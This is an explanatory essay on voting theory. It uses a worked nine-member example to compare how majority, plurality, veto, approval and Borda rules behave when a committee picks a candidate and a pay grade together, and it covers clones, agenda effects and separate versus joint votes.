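# Choosing a Voting Rule When a Committee Decides a Candidate and a Pay Grade Together: Majority, Veto, Approval and Borda

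## The decision, the four rules and a worked example

A committee that fills a post often has to choose the person and the pay grade together. Social choice theory is the study of how a group with differing preferences can reach one decision. Most of its examples concern elections, but the theory also applies to other kinds of options. *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) uses the word "candidates" to cover rival budgets, jury verdicts and applicants for a faculty position. An option can also be a person paired with a pay grade.

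A committee is filling a post with two finalists, Ada and Ben, and two possible grades, high and low. It must choose one of four pairs: Ada-high, Ada-low, Ben-high or Ben-low. Because nobody can be appointed without a grade, the choice is among pairs even when the agenda lists the candidate and the grade as separate items. The committee can hold a separate vote, in which members vote once on the candidate and once on the grade and the chair combines the two results, or a joint vote, in which members vote once on the four pairs.

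Voting separately on the candidate and the pay grade is easier for everybody, and for some members it does no harm. But a member's view on one may depend on the other. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a group ordering a shared menu, where the main course can change which wine people want. Candidates and pay are at least as closely linked. A member may think the high grade is right for a candidate with fifteen years' experience and absurd for one with three.

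### Separable preferences

A member has separable preferences if their ranking of the grades is the same whoever gets the job, and their ranking of the candidates is the same at every grade. With two candidates and two grades, that amounts to two conditions:

- the member prefers Ada-high to Ben-high exactly when they prefer Ada-low to Ben-low;
- the member prefers Ada-high to Ada-low exactly when they prefer Ben-high to Ben-low.

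A member who favours Ben and also believes in paying well might rank the pairs Ben-high, Ben-low, Ada-high, Ada-low. This ranking is separable because the member prefers Ben at either grade and the high grade for either candidate.

*How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives an example of a ranking that is not separable. A ballot has one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build more prisons. A voter who thinks the jails are already overcrowded might rank passing both first, passing neither second, new prisons alone third and longer sentences alone last. This voter wants longer sentences only if the new prisons are built.

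Dependence can also run in only one direction. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) includes a ranking in which the voter always wants the same result on one issue, but what they want on the other depends on the first issue's outcome. This pattern is probably more natural in a hiring committee, where a member may be sure which candidate they want but prefer a different pay grade depending on who is hired, or the reverse.

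With four pairs, a ranking without ties is separable exactly when the top and bottom pairs share neither candidate nor grade. For example, if Ada-low is first and Ben-high is last, then Ada-low ranks above Ben-low and Ada-high ranks above Ben-high, so the member prefers Ada at both grades. Ada-low also ranks above Ada-high, and Ben-low above Ben-high, so the member prefers the low grade for both people. Conversely, a member with separable preferences must put their preferred candidate at their preferred grade first and the other candidate at the other grade last.

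Four pairs allow 24 rankings without ties. Brams and colleagues list all 24 and find that eight are separable, or "independent" in their terminology. Of the other sixteen, eight have dependence in one direction and eight in both. Adding another two-way question, such as full-time or part-time, would leave only 384 separable rankings out of 40,320, which is under 1 per cent. These figures count possible rankings, and real members do not pick theirs at random. A committee's members could all have separable preferences, but this can't be taken for granted.

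### The rules

Brams and Fishburn define a voting rule as the kind of ballot a member may cast, together with the way of counting the ballots to find a winner. The four rules considered here are majority, veto, approval and Borda. Plurality is also included because it is the method most people know.

With two options, majority rule picks the one that more members prefer, and May's theorem of 1952 is a strong argument for using the rule in that case. With more options, the committee applies majority rule to two at a time. Four candidate-grade pairs make six such contests, and each pair is in three of them. An option that beats every other option in these contests is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option ought to win. There is not always a Condorcet winner, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C,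 and another C to A.

Under plurality, each member names one option, and the option named most often wins. The ballot does not record a member's second, third or last choice.

Under the veto rule, each member votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. Despite the name, a single vote against a pair does not eliminate it. Some writers call the rule anti-plurality and others call it negative voting, but Brams and Fishburn use "negative voting" for a different ballot, on which a member casts one vote either for or against an option.

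Under the Borda rule, members rank all *m* options. A first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. The option with the most points wins. Jean-Charles de Borda advocated the method in 1781, and it is now used mainly in elections that, like a committee's, have few voters and few options.

Plurality, veto and Borda look like three unrelated ideas, but all of them are positional scoring rules. A positional scoring rule gives fixed points to each place in a member's ranking and elects the option with the highest total. The points form a list, or vector, (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₘ), in which no place earns more than the place above it and first place earns more than last. If *n*₁(*x*) is the number of members who rank option *x* first, *n*₂(*x*) the number who rank it second, and so on, then the score of *x* is

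*S*(*x*) = *s*₁*n*₁(*x*) + *s*₂*n*₂(*x*) + … + *s*ₘ*n*ₘ(*x*).

For four options the vectors are:

- plurality: (1, 0, 0, 0);
- veto: (1, 1, 1, 0);
- Borda: (3, 2, 1, 0).

The veto vector (1, 1, 1, 0) is equivalent to (0, 0, 0, −1), which expresses a vote against an option more literally by subtracting one point for each last place. Adding 1 to every entry of the second vector gives the first. This raises every option's score by the same amount, so the winner does not change. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number does not change the winner either. Only the relative size of the steps between places matters, and a committee could choose its own steps. Brandt and colleagues note that the Formula One world championship has used a vector beginning 25, 18, 15, 12 since 2010.

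Approval voting is the exception because it is not, strictly speaking, a positional rule. Each member marks as many options as they like, and the most-marked option wins. It is easily confused with *k*-approval, a positional rule that *Policy Aggregation* (2024) defines by a vector of *k* ones followed by zeros. Under *k*-approval, *k* is the same for everybody, whereas approval voting lets each member decide how many options to mark, so a ballot over four pairs may work like (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 0). Two members with identical rankings can therefore add different points to the same pair, which means that rankings alone are not enough to work out which pair wins. Brams and Fishburn class approval voting with the nonranked procedures for this reason.

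The same point affects what counts as an honest ballot. A sincere vote is a ballot that agrees with the member's true ranking. In a joint vote under plurality, that means naming the favourite pair; under veto, voting against the worst pair; under Borda, writing down the true order. Each of these rules leaves a member with exactly one sincere ballot. Under approval, a ballot is sincere if it never marks an option while leaving a preferred one unmarked. A member who ranks four pairs can mark the top one, the top two or the top three and be sincere each time. (Marking all four, or none, is also allowed but cannot affect the result.)

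### Nine members, four groups

We will compare the rules using one committee of nine members, who fall into four groups. Everyone within a group has the same ranking, and nobody is indifferent between any two pairs.

| Group | Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Ada-high | Ada-low | Ben-low | Ben-high |
| 2 | 2 | Ada-low | Ada-high | Ben-low | Ben-high |
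| 3 | 2 | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-high | Ben-high |
| 4 | 3 | Ben-high | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-high |

An ordinary committee member could hold any of these rankings. The two members of group 1 think Ada is the stronger candidate and want her pay to reflect her long experience. They would accept Ben, but he is newer to the work, and they see no case for starting him on the high grade. The grade they prefer therefore depends on who is hired, though they firmly prefer Ada.

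The two members of Group 2 also prefer Ada, and they want to protect the budget. They prefer the low grade for either candidate, and Ada at either grade. Theirs is the only separable ranking in the committee. The quick test confirms this, because their top choice, Ada-low, and their bottom choice, Ben-high, differ in both candidate and grade.

The two members of group 3 always want the low grade, but their choice of candidate depends on the grade. They see the low-grade post as a junior one in which Ben would grow, so they prefer him for it. The high grade brings responsibility for a team, so if the committee insists on that grade, they want Ada, who has run a team before.

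The three members of group 4 are convinced Ben is the better appointment. They expect another employer to bid for him, so they want to offer the high grade, though they would still take him at the low one. They have doubts about Ada and would not want to pay her the high grade. Like group 1, they are settled on the person but not on the grade.

So seven of the nine members have preferences that are not separable, but for each of them only one of the two answers depends on the other. This is a fairly mild form of the problem. No member is like the prison voter, whose answer to each question depends on the answer to the other.

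### The results of sincere voting

Suppose everyone votes sincerely. The separate vote needs a further assumption, because members of group 1 want the high grade if Ada is chosen and the low grade if Ben is, so they have no single sincere vote on the grade alone. The usual assumption is that members vote for the candidate and the grade in their favourite pair, so group 1 votes for Ada and for the high grade. Brandt and colleagues call such voters optimistic, because they vote as if the other decision will go their way.

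The rules then disagree, even though the committee has only nine members and four options. Separate majority votes on the candidate and the pay grade produce one pair, while two-way majority votes on whole pairs produce another. According to *A problem with referendums*, when some voters' preferences are not separable, majority voting on each issue may fail to select the Condorcet winner even though one exists.

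Voting rules can disagree even when pay grades are not involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Plurality elects a candidate whom 13 of the voters rank last, a second candidate is the Condorcet winner, and a third wins under Borda. Specialists have disagreed since Condorcet and Borda's time about whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner has the better claim, so a committee cannot choose a rule just by asking which one is correct.

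For the nine members, sincere votes give these results:

| Procedure | Winning pair |
|---|---|
| Separate majority votes on candidate and grade | Ben-high |
| Plurality on pairs | Ben-high |
| Majority on pairs, two at a time | Ben-low |
| Borda on pairs | Ada-low |
| Veto on pairs | Ada-low and Ben-low tie |
| Approval on pairs | Depends on where members draw the line |

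## Drawing up the list of pairs

The results so far all depend on a list of four pairs. Before any vote, the committee or its chair draws up this list by deciding which grades are open to each candidate and whether members may choose to appoint nobody. Given the nine members' preferences, each of these decisions can change who gets the job.

Suppose the organisation's pay policy requires ten years' experience for the high grade and Ben has only six, so the pair Ben-high comes off the list. The committee can still hold a joint vote on the other three pairs. If it votes on the candidate and the grade separately, it needs an extra rule, because one majority could choose Ben and another could choose the high grade.

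The list can also grow. Suppose the pay scale has an entry grade below low and a top grade above high. Every member thinks the entry grade is too little for Ben and ranks Ben-entry immediately below Ben-low. Every member also thinks the top grade is too much for Ben and ranks Ben-top immediately below Ben-high. If the members vote sincerely, the results are as follows. (Approval is missing because rankings alone do not settle it.)

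| List | Plurality | Majority, two at a time | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four original pairs | Ben-high | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-low and Ben-low tie |
| Without Ben-high | Ben-low | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-low |
| Without Ada-high | Ada-low | Ben-low | Ben-low | Ben-low |
| With Ben-entry added | Ben-high | Ben-low | Ben-low | Ada-low, Ben-low and Ben-entry tie |
| With Ben-top added | Ben-high | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-low, Ben-low and Ben-high tie |

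Only the majority column stays the same throughout. Ada-high wins under none of these rules, yet striking it out changes the result under the other three. Under veto, a chair who knows the rankings can choose between Ada-low and Ben-low just by deciding which of the two high-grade pairs to leave off. (The chair may also control the order of votes, which matters when the committee takes the pairs two at a time.)

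### Clones

Most of these effects come from similar options. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, defines a set of clones as two or more options, but not the whole list, such that no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if deleting one clone never changes whether a member of the set wins or whether any particular option outside it wins.

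The original list already contains clones, Ada-high and Ada-low. All nine members rank them next to each other, though they disagree about which is better. Ben's two pairs are not clones, because group 3 ranks both of Ada's pairs between them.

When a committee chooses pairs, a clone can simply be the same candidate one grade lower. In an ordinary election, a clone has to be a real person who is willing to stand, and Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) concede in *Cloning in Elections* that such a person may be hard to recruit.

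Under plurality, clones hurt each other by splitting their support. Tideman learned this at 12, when he ran for class treasurer against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The nine-member committee has the same problem. Four members put Ada first, but they split evenly between her two pay grades, and Ben-high wins with three votes. Removing any one of the three losing pairs would stop Ben-high from winning.

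An extra grade splits support only if a candidate's supporters disagree about it. Ben-top takes no votes from Ben-high while all three members of group 4 prefer Ben-high. If one of them decides that the rival employer's bid justifies the top grade, Ben-high drops to two votes and ties with the other three original pairs. More generally, Elkind and colleagues prove that when all voters rank the clones in the same order, the highest-ranked clone keeps every first place that the original had.

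Under veto, clones distort the result because members agree on how to rank them. Six members vote against Ben-high when Ben-top is not on the list. When Ben-top is added, all six vote against it instead, and Ben-high moves from last place into a three-way tie for first. Adding Ada-top as well, just below Ada-high in every ranking, would take group 4's three votes too. All four original pairs would then tie for first, with no votes against them.

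Elkind and colleagues describe veto's "extreme vulnerability" to cloning and show that any losing option can at least tie for first place if it has enough clones. If an option has *v* votes against it, *v* + 1 versions are always enough, however members order them, because at least one version will be nobody's last choice. For Ben-high that means seven versions. But two are enough if all members agree which is worse, as they often will when the versions are steps on a pay scale.

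Ben-entry shows a different weakness. Every member prefers Ben-low to it, but nobody ranks it last, so it ties for first place.

### Adding and deleting options under Borda

Under Borda, adding a pair to the list gives each existing pair one extra point for every member who ranks it above the new one. When Ben-entry is added, Ben-low gains nine points because all nine members rank it above Ben-entry. Ada-low gains four, because only groups 1 and 2 rank it above Ben-entry. Ada-low's total rises from 17 to 21 and Ben-low's from 16 to 25, which puts Ben-low ahead. Ben-entry scores 16 and could never have won, since everyone prefers Ben-low.

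The effect doesn't require a perfect clone. If everyone prefers Ben-low to Ben-entry, Ben-low wins if at least two members rank Ben-entry above Ada-low.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, call plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive", because clones lower an option's chances under plurality and raise them under Borda. According to a theorem of Elkind and colleagues, cloning can make a losing option a Borda winner, given a favourable ordering of the clones, if and only if there is no other option that every voter prefers to it. Ben-high meets that condition, although six of the nine members rank it last and it has the lowest Borda total, 9. If three more versions of it are added and every member ranks them just below it, Ben-high wins with 36 points to Ada-low's 35.

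Clones are only the simplest case. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, give a general method for helping *x* against *y*, which is to add an option *z* against which *x* has a much better margin than *y* does. This works whether or not *z* is close to *x*, and whether *z* beats both or loses to both. They conclude that the Borda rule is "very easy to manipulate" by adding or deleting options.

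Feld and Grofman's example of deletion has seven voters choosing a position on a line, which could be a pay scale. Four want 0, two want 10 and one wants 15, and each voter prefers positions closer to their own. Because a line has infinitely many positions, they replace the count of points with a length. For each position, they add up how much of the line each voter prefers to it, and they elect the position with the smallest total. On an unlimited line, 0 wins with a total of 70, against 90 for 10, and is also the Condorcet winner.

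Feld and Grofman say that the winner moves to 10 when the line is limited to positions from 0 to 15. By their own measure, positions 0 and 10 in fact tie at 45 each, but the limit does help 10. It removes the positions just below 0, which had counted against 10 because the four voters at 0 preferred them to it. If the list contains only the three positions that somebody wants, 10 wins outright, with 9 ordinary Borda points to 8 for position 0 and 4 for position 15. A committee that takes the sensible-sounding step of listing only the grades some member favours is making the same kind of cut.

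Nurmi's *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications* gives a smaller example with seven voters. Borda ranks three options C, B, A, but if B is removed, A beats C by four votes to three. Nurmi also cites a result by Peter Fishburn implying that the Borda winner among eight options may lose in all but one of the shorter lists that include it.

Borda is still easy to steer, but none of this is a reason to prefer plurality or veto. Kamwa and Merlin (2015), in *Scoring rules over subsets of alternatives*, construct a profile of 102 voters and four options in which removing the last-placed option completely reverses the order of the other three, whichever positional scoring rule the voters use before and after. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, report that Donald Saari compared these rules across every possible shorter list and proved that Borda allows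 the fewest inconsistent choices.

Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, thinks that strategic use of added options is "not greatly to be feared". He does criticise the Borda count for treating every step in a ranking as equally large, which penalises an option for being unlike the others. He offers two corrections that shrink the steps between options that voters' rankings show to be similar. These often, but not always, cancel the effect of an added option, and Dummett questions whether cancelling it completely would be desirable. His doubt has some merit, because five members rank even Ben-entry above Ada-low, and a colleague could fairly take this as a sign that they want Ben badly. But his reassurance about strategic use seems weaker for pay grades, where anyone who can add a pair to the list can make a clone by listing the same candidate at another grade.

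### Why majority and approval are less exposed

The result of a majority vote between two pairs depends only on how members rank those two. Salles notes in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that majority rule therefore meets the condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that every rule based on scores violates it. Ben-low beats Ada-low by five votes to four whatever else is on the list. A new pair can stop Ben-low from being the Condorcet winner only by tying with it or beating it, and a pair that everyone ranks below Ben-low can't do either.

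The protection is weaker when there is no Condorcet winner. The committee then needs a further rule, and clones can affect its outcome. Tideman shows, for instance, that electing the option with the most two-way wins is not independent of clones. He designed another method, ranked pairs, to avoid the problem. It accepts the results of the two-way contests from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted.

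Approval voting avoids vote-splitting because a member can mark a new pair without unmarking an old one. Tideman points out that if voters see no difference between some options, they will mark all of them or none, so the number of such "perfect clones" will not affect whether one of them wins. But pairs that differ only in pay grade are rarely perfect clones. Members care about the difference, and adding a new pair may change which of the old ones they mark.

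Suppose each of the nine members marks two pairs. Ada-low wins with six marks to Ben-low's five. Now add Ben-entry, which the two members of group 3 rank between Ben-low and Ada-low. They can vote sincerely in either of two ways. If they still accept everything down to Ada-low, they mark three pairs and Ada-low still wins. If they keep to two marks, they mark Ben-low and Ben-entry, so Ada-low falls to four marks and Ben-low wins with five.

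Elkind and colleagues describe the same effect in a survey that asks consumers to name their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, the rest rank them in the reverse order, and Nikon wins because it is on every ballot. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters are likely to name both, and a Sony wins. A committee using approval should therefore not tell its members how many pairs to mark.

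### Appointing nobody

"Appoint nobody" is not a pair, since it has no grade, but it is often a real possibility. Adding it to the ballot as a fifth option can change which pair wins. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 would rather leave the post empty than take Ben-high, and group 4 would rather leave it empty than take Ada at either grade. Everyone prefers Ben-low to an empty post, but only six members prefer Ada-low to one. Under Borda, the fifth option therefore adds nine points to Ben-low's score and six to Ada-low's, and Ben-low wins by 25 to 23. Ben-low would not have won without "Appoint nobody" on the ballot, although that option gets only 12 points.

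No member ranks the empty post last, so under veto it ties for first with Ada-low and Ben-low. If all nine members instead preferred any appointment to none, they would all vote against the empty post and the four pairs would tie.

It is simpler to keep "appoint nobody" off the joint ballot and hold a final vote between the winning pair and an empty post. Majority rule is easiest to justify when there are only two options. The committee should agree beforehand that a vote for the empty post means advertising again. If it meant appointing the runner-up, the runner-up's supporters would have a reason to vote down a pair they could accept. In an approval vote, members can also use the empty post as a threshold, marking every pair they would prefer to a vacancy.

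### Working rules for the list

Every candidate should be paired with the same grades, preferably those on the organisation's published scale. Feld and Grofman would use Borda only where the set of options is unambiguous, and a published scale comes close to meeting that condition. Any rule that closes some grades to less experienced candidates should predate the applications. Using the same grades for everyone stops anyone from adding Ben-entry alone, but the choice of grades can still affect the result. Suppose the committee opens the entry grade to both candidates and everyone ranks Ada-entry just below Ada-low. Under Borda, Ada-low and Ben-low then tie at 30 points each, whereas Ada-low won on the shorter list.

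The committee should also fix the list before anyone knows the members' preferences, because a person who doesn't know the rankings can't tell which addition would help their side. If the committee waits, members may start a contest over the list. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes two parties that take turns adding candidates under Borda, each cancelling the other's last advantage. The only way to stop this is to restrict who may stand, which then amounts to a first round of voting. For the same reason, the whole committee should approve the list, even if the chair drafts it.

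Once the list is fixed, the committee should remove a pair only if every member ranks it below the same other listed pair. For example, the chair can ask whether anyone prefers Ben-entry to Ben-low, and if even one member does, Ben-entry stays on the list. The committee could not remove any of the four original pairs, because each is some member's favourite.

Removing a pair that fails this test is harmless under plurality, because nobody voting sincerely would have chosen it, and it cannot change the Condorcet winner. It can change the result under Borda and veto. Under Borda, removing Ben-entry from the longer list turns Ben-low's 25–21 lead over Ada-low into a 17–16 defeat. Under veto, removing Ben-top sends six votes back to Ben-high. A committee using either rule should decide whether to remove such pairs when it draws up the list, and should not change the list after that.

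## Voting on the candidate and the grade separately

The usual procedure is to hold two separate majority votes, which do not require a list of pairs. Suppose the nine members cast both votes on one slip of paper, so that nobody knows either result when voting, and each again votes for the candidate and the grade in their favourite pair.

| Group | Members | Favourite pair | Vote on candidate | Vote on grade |
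|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Ada-high | Ada | High |
| 2 | 2 | Ada-low | Ada | Low |
| 3 | 2 | Ben-low | Ben | Low |
| 4 | 3 | Ben-high | Ben | High |

Ben wins by five votes to four, and so does the high grade, so the committee appoints Ben at the high grade. Six of the nine members rank that pair last. It would lose 6–3 to any of the other three pairs in a two-way vote, which makes it a Condorcet loser.

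Groups 3 and 4 formed the majority for Ben, and groups 1 and 4 formed the majority for the high grade. But group 3 wanted Ben only at the low grade, and group 1 wanted the high grade only for Ada. Neither group could state its condition on the slips.

### The paradox of multiple elections

With three questions, the winning combination can be one that nobody voted for. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, gave this result its name. Their best-known example has 13 voters. Endriss (2023), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, presents it as three yes-or-no questions:

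| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | 3 |
| No, yes, no | 3 |
| No, no, yes | 3 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 1 |
| Yes, yes, no | 1 |
| Yes, no, yes | 1 |
| No, yes, yes | 1 |
| No, no, no | 0 |

On each of the three questions, six people vote yes and seven vote no. All three proposals fail, even though "no, no, no" is the only combination that nobody voted for.

Something similar happened in Los Angeles County in November 1990, when about 1.8 million people voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found that none of them had voted for the winning combination, which they concede is unsurprising given 268 million possible combinations. The votes on three related environmental bond measures in the same election are more telling. On these, 26 per cent of voters chose yes on all three and 25 per cent chose no on all three. Less than 6 per cent chose the winning combination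 of yes, no and yes, which ranked fifth out of eight.

The full paradox cannot occur when a committee decides only a candidate and a grade. Two majorities of the same nine people must overlap, so at least one member voted for both halves of the winning pair. But that pair can still come third of the four possible pairs in number of votes. A similar result occurred in 1993, when the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Another 36 per cent supported the trade agreement alone and 32 per cent the budget alone.

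The majority for the candidate and the majority for the grade may have only one member in common. If four members favour Ada-low, four favour Ben-high and one favours Ben-low, then Ben and the low grade each win 5–4, even though the other eight members may all rank Ben-low last.

Brams and colleagues note that their paradox concerns first choices and does not show that most voters would prefer some other combination. In the nine-member committee, Ben-high has more first places than any other pair, so there is no paradox by their definition. The objection to Ben-high instead comes entirely from the lower places in members' rankings.

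They also show that voting separately is equivalent to a points system in which each ballot gives a combination one point for every component they share and takes away one for every component on which they differ. A ballot for Ben and high therefore gives 2 points to Ben-high, 0 to Ben-low and Ada-high, and −2 to Ada-low. The count treats every member as if their last choice were the combination that has nothing in common with their first. That is true of members with separable preferences, but here it is true only of group 2. The nine ballots give Ben-high 2 points, Ben-low and Ada-high 0 each, and Ada-low −2. Ada-low comes last, although no member ranks it last and it wins under Borda when members give their real rankings.

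### The exposure problem

The members of group 1 take a risk when they vote for the high grade. If Ada loses, they will have helped to give Ben the grade they least want him to have. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this an exposure problem, a term from auction theory. A bidder who wants two items only as a set, but must buy them in separate auctions, may win one and have to pay for it without getting the other.

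A member's vote on the grade matters only if the other eight split evenly. The member therefore needs to know how likely Ada is to win when that happens, which may be very different from her overall chance of winning. A tie on one question is evidence about what the voters want, and so about how they will decide the other question.

Ahn and Oliveros give an extreme example of this with two propositions. Almost every voter wants both to pass, but slightly prefers passing neither to passing only one. A few voters want both to fail, and a few want only the first to pass. One would expect the typical voter to vote yes on both, and both to pass.

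Now suppose a typical voter asks when a yes vote on the first proposition would make a difference. It would do so only if half of the other voters opposed that proposition, and the only people who oppose it are those who want both to fail. In a large electorate, some of the remaining voters will want the first proposition alone. Supporters of the second proposition would then be in a minority, so it would fail, and the typical voter should vote no on the first. In the only equilibrium that Ahn and Oliveros find, typical voters vote no on both propositions and both fail, although nearly everyone wanted both to pass. (An equilibrium here is a set of voting plans in which nobody could do better by changing their own, and they exclude plans that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.)

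This collapse requires a large electorate. In a committee of nine with very few dissenters, if four colleagues oppose the first proposition, the other four are probably all typical voters. A typical member's two yes votes would then carry both propositions.

Exposure is just as real in a small committee. For either member of group 1, the other eight members split 4–4 on the grade, and Ben wins the vote on the candidate. By voting for the low grade, that member would have got Ben-low, their third choice, instead of Ben-high, their last. Similarly, either member of group 3 could have voted for Ada and got Ada-high, also their third choice, instead of Ben-high. If one member of group 1 and one member of group 3 had both made these changes, the result would have been Ada-low, the second choice of both.

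An obvious remedy is to announce the tallies and let members change their votes. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* examines this procedure, with one member changing one vote at a time. If a member of group 1 moves first and switches to the low grade, the committee reaches Ben-low and nobody can improve on it alone. But if a member of group 3 moves first, the votes can go round in a circle:

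1. The group 3 member switches to Ada, and the result changes from Ben-high to Ada-high.
2. A member of group 4 now prefers the low grade and switches to it, which gives Ada-low.
3. With the low grade in place, the group 3 member returns to Ben, which gives Ben-low.
4. The group 4 member returns to the high grade, and the committee is back at Ben-high.

*Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* proves that, on two-way questions, such cycles cannot happen if there is a single order of the questions in which no member's view on a question depends on a later one. Here no order works, because group 3's choice of candidate depends on the grade, while the grade that groups 1 and 4 want depends on the candidate. In the paper's simulations, cycles were common when members knew the exact tallies, as they would after a show of hands among nine people, and almost disappeared when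 members were unsure of them.

### Taking one vote before the other

The committee can reduce the exposure problem by settling one question before it votes on the other. If it votes on the candidate first, Ben wins 5–4. Members then know that the grade is for Ben, and the low grade wins 6–3. If it votes on the grade first, the high grade wins 5–4, and Ada then beats Ben 6–3 at that grade. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides whether the committee appoints Ben at the low grade or Ada at the high grade.

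Both results are better than Ben-high. Lacy and Niou showed that voting on two-way questions in sequence never elects a Condorcet loser. Endriss gives a short proof, which is that the winner beats another combination in the last vote. But the procedure can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, as it does when this committee starts with the grade.

It is better here to vote on the candidate first. Seven of the nine members prefer the same candidate whatever the grade, but only four prefer the same grade whoever is hired. Voting on the candidate first therefore leaves two members, rather than five, having to guess the result of the second vote when they cast the first. If every member's choice of candidate were independent of the grade, sincere voting in this order would always find the Condorcet winner if there was one. The winning pair beats the other candidate at the same grade, so its candidate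 wins the first vote. It also beats the same candidate at the other grade, so its grade wins the second.

So far, members have voted in the first round as if the second would produce the result they want. Suppose instead that they all know one another's rankings and think ahead. They can then use backward induction, which means working out how the second round would go and using that to decide how to vote in the first.

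| First question | If this wins | The second vote gives |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Ada | Ada-low, 7–2 |
| Candidate | Ben | Ben-low, 6–3 |
| Grade | High | Ada-high, 6–3 |
| Grade | Low | Ben-low, 5–4 |

Ben-low wins 5–4 whichever vote comes first. Members are in effect choosing between Ada-low and Ben-low if they vote on the candidate first, and between Ada-high and Ben-low if they vote on the grade first. Ben-low wins both times because it is the Condorcet winner. Such a pair always wins the second vote if the first leaves it available, so when members foresee this, a majority will vote to keep it available.

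Members who think ahead sometimes vote against the grade they want. When the committee votes on the grade first, group 2 votes for the high grade, although its members prefer the low grade for both candidates, because Ben would get the job if the low grade won. Group 4 votes for the low grade, although its members want Ben on the high grade, because Ada would get the job if the high grade won.

*Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) gives a similar example, in which three residents vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. One resident wants both, and wants each whether or not the other is built. This resident still votes against the pool, because the other two would reject the tennis court if the pool were approved, and this resident prefers a tennis court alone to a pool alone. Separable preferences therefore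 do not guarantee sincere voting when the votes are held in sequence.

The analysis assumes that all members know one another's rankings and expect the others to reason as they do. That may be roughly true of nine colleagues after a long discussion, but it is much less plausible straight after the interviews. Voting with foresight can also produce very poor results when there are many questions. Xia and colleagues prove that with ten yes-or-no questions and at least 201 voters, the foreseen result can be among the bottom seven of the 1,024 combinations in every voter's ranking, and all voters can prefer the same 969 other combinations to it. With only two questions, each with two options, there is never another pair that everyone prefers to the foreseen result.

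### The case for separate votes

When all members of a committee have separable preferences, few methods are better than two votes on one slip. Each member, including those in group 2, has one sincere vote on each question and could not do better with any other ballot, whatever their colleagues do.

If all members have separable preferences, separate votes also select the Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose most members prefer Ben and most prefer the low grade, so separate votes select Ben-low. In majority votes between pairs, Ben-high and Ada-low both lose to Ben-low, and Ada-high loses to Ada-low, so only Ben-low could beat every other pair.

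Voting separately also keeps the ballots short. Three candidates and five grades make 15 pairs, which is a lot to rank, and if members name only their first choice, the votes may be too scattered to settle anything. Endriss calculates that if 20 voters choose among the 1,024 possible combinations of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is about an 83 per cent chance that no combination gets more than one vote.

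Adding a third question weakens the case for separate votes, even when preferences are separable. Three members voting on three questions could each be outvoted on a different one. If each member cares more about the question they lost than about the other two together, all three would prefer the opposite result on every question.

The strongest theoretical argument for separate votes is that, under certain conditions, only they can be strategyproof, meaning that no member can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, proved that when preferences are strict and separable, every strategyproof rule is decomposable. Such a rule consists of one rule that picks the candidate from members' rankings of the candidates and another that picks the grade from their rankings of the grades. The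 theorem requires a rich domain, meaning roughly that the possible rankings include enough different ways of weighing one question against the other. It also assumes that any pair can win. A majority vote between Ada-high and Ben-low alone is strategyproof but not decomposable, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the other two pairs cannot win.

An example shows what the theorem rules out. Two members both prefer Ada and the low grade. The first ranks the pairs Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-low, Ben-high, and would rather compromise on the grade. The second ranks them Ada-low, Ben-low, Ada-high, Ben-high, and would rather compromise on the candidate. A decomposable rule must treat these ballots as identical. Borda does not, because it gives Ada-high two points from the first member and one from the second.

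The separate rules must each be strategyproof. Majority rule is strategyproof when there are two candidates. For grades, choosing the median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has an ideal grade and likes other grades less the further they are from it in either direction. The committee lines up the nine ideal grades from lowest to highest and chooses the fifth. A member who wants a grade above the median cannot raise the median by naming an even higher grade, and can only lower it by naming a grade below it.

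A committee can also adjust the median by adding fixed votes. *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) describes a result by Moulin on rules that use only members' ideal points. If such a rule is strategyproof, treats members equally and never picks a result when everyone prefers another, it takes the median of the *n* real votes and *n* − 1 fixed "phantom" votes. A nine-member committee would add eight phantoms. Placing four at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. With five at the bottom and three at the top, a higher grade needs the support of six members, which might suit a committee with a tight budget.

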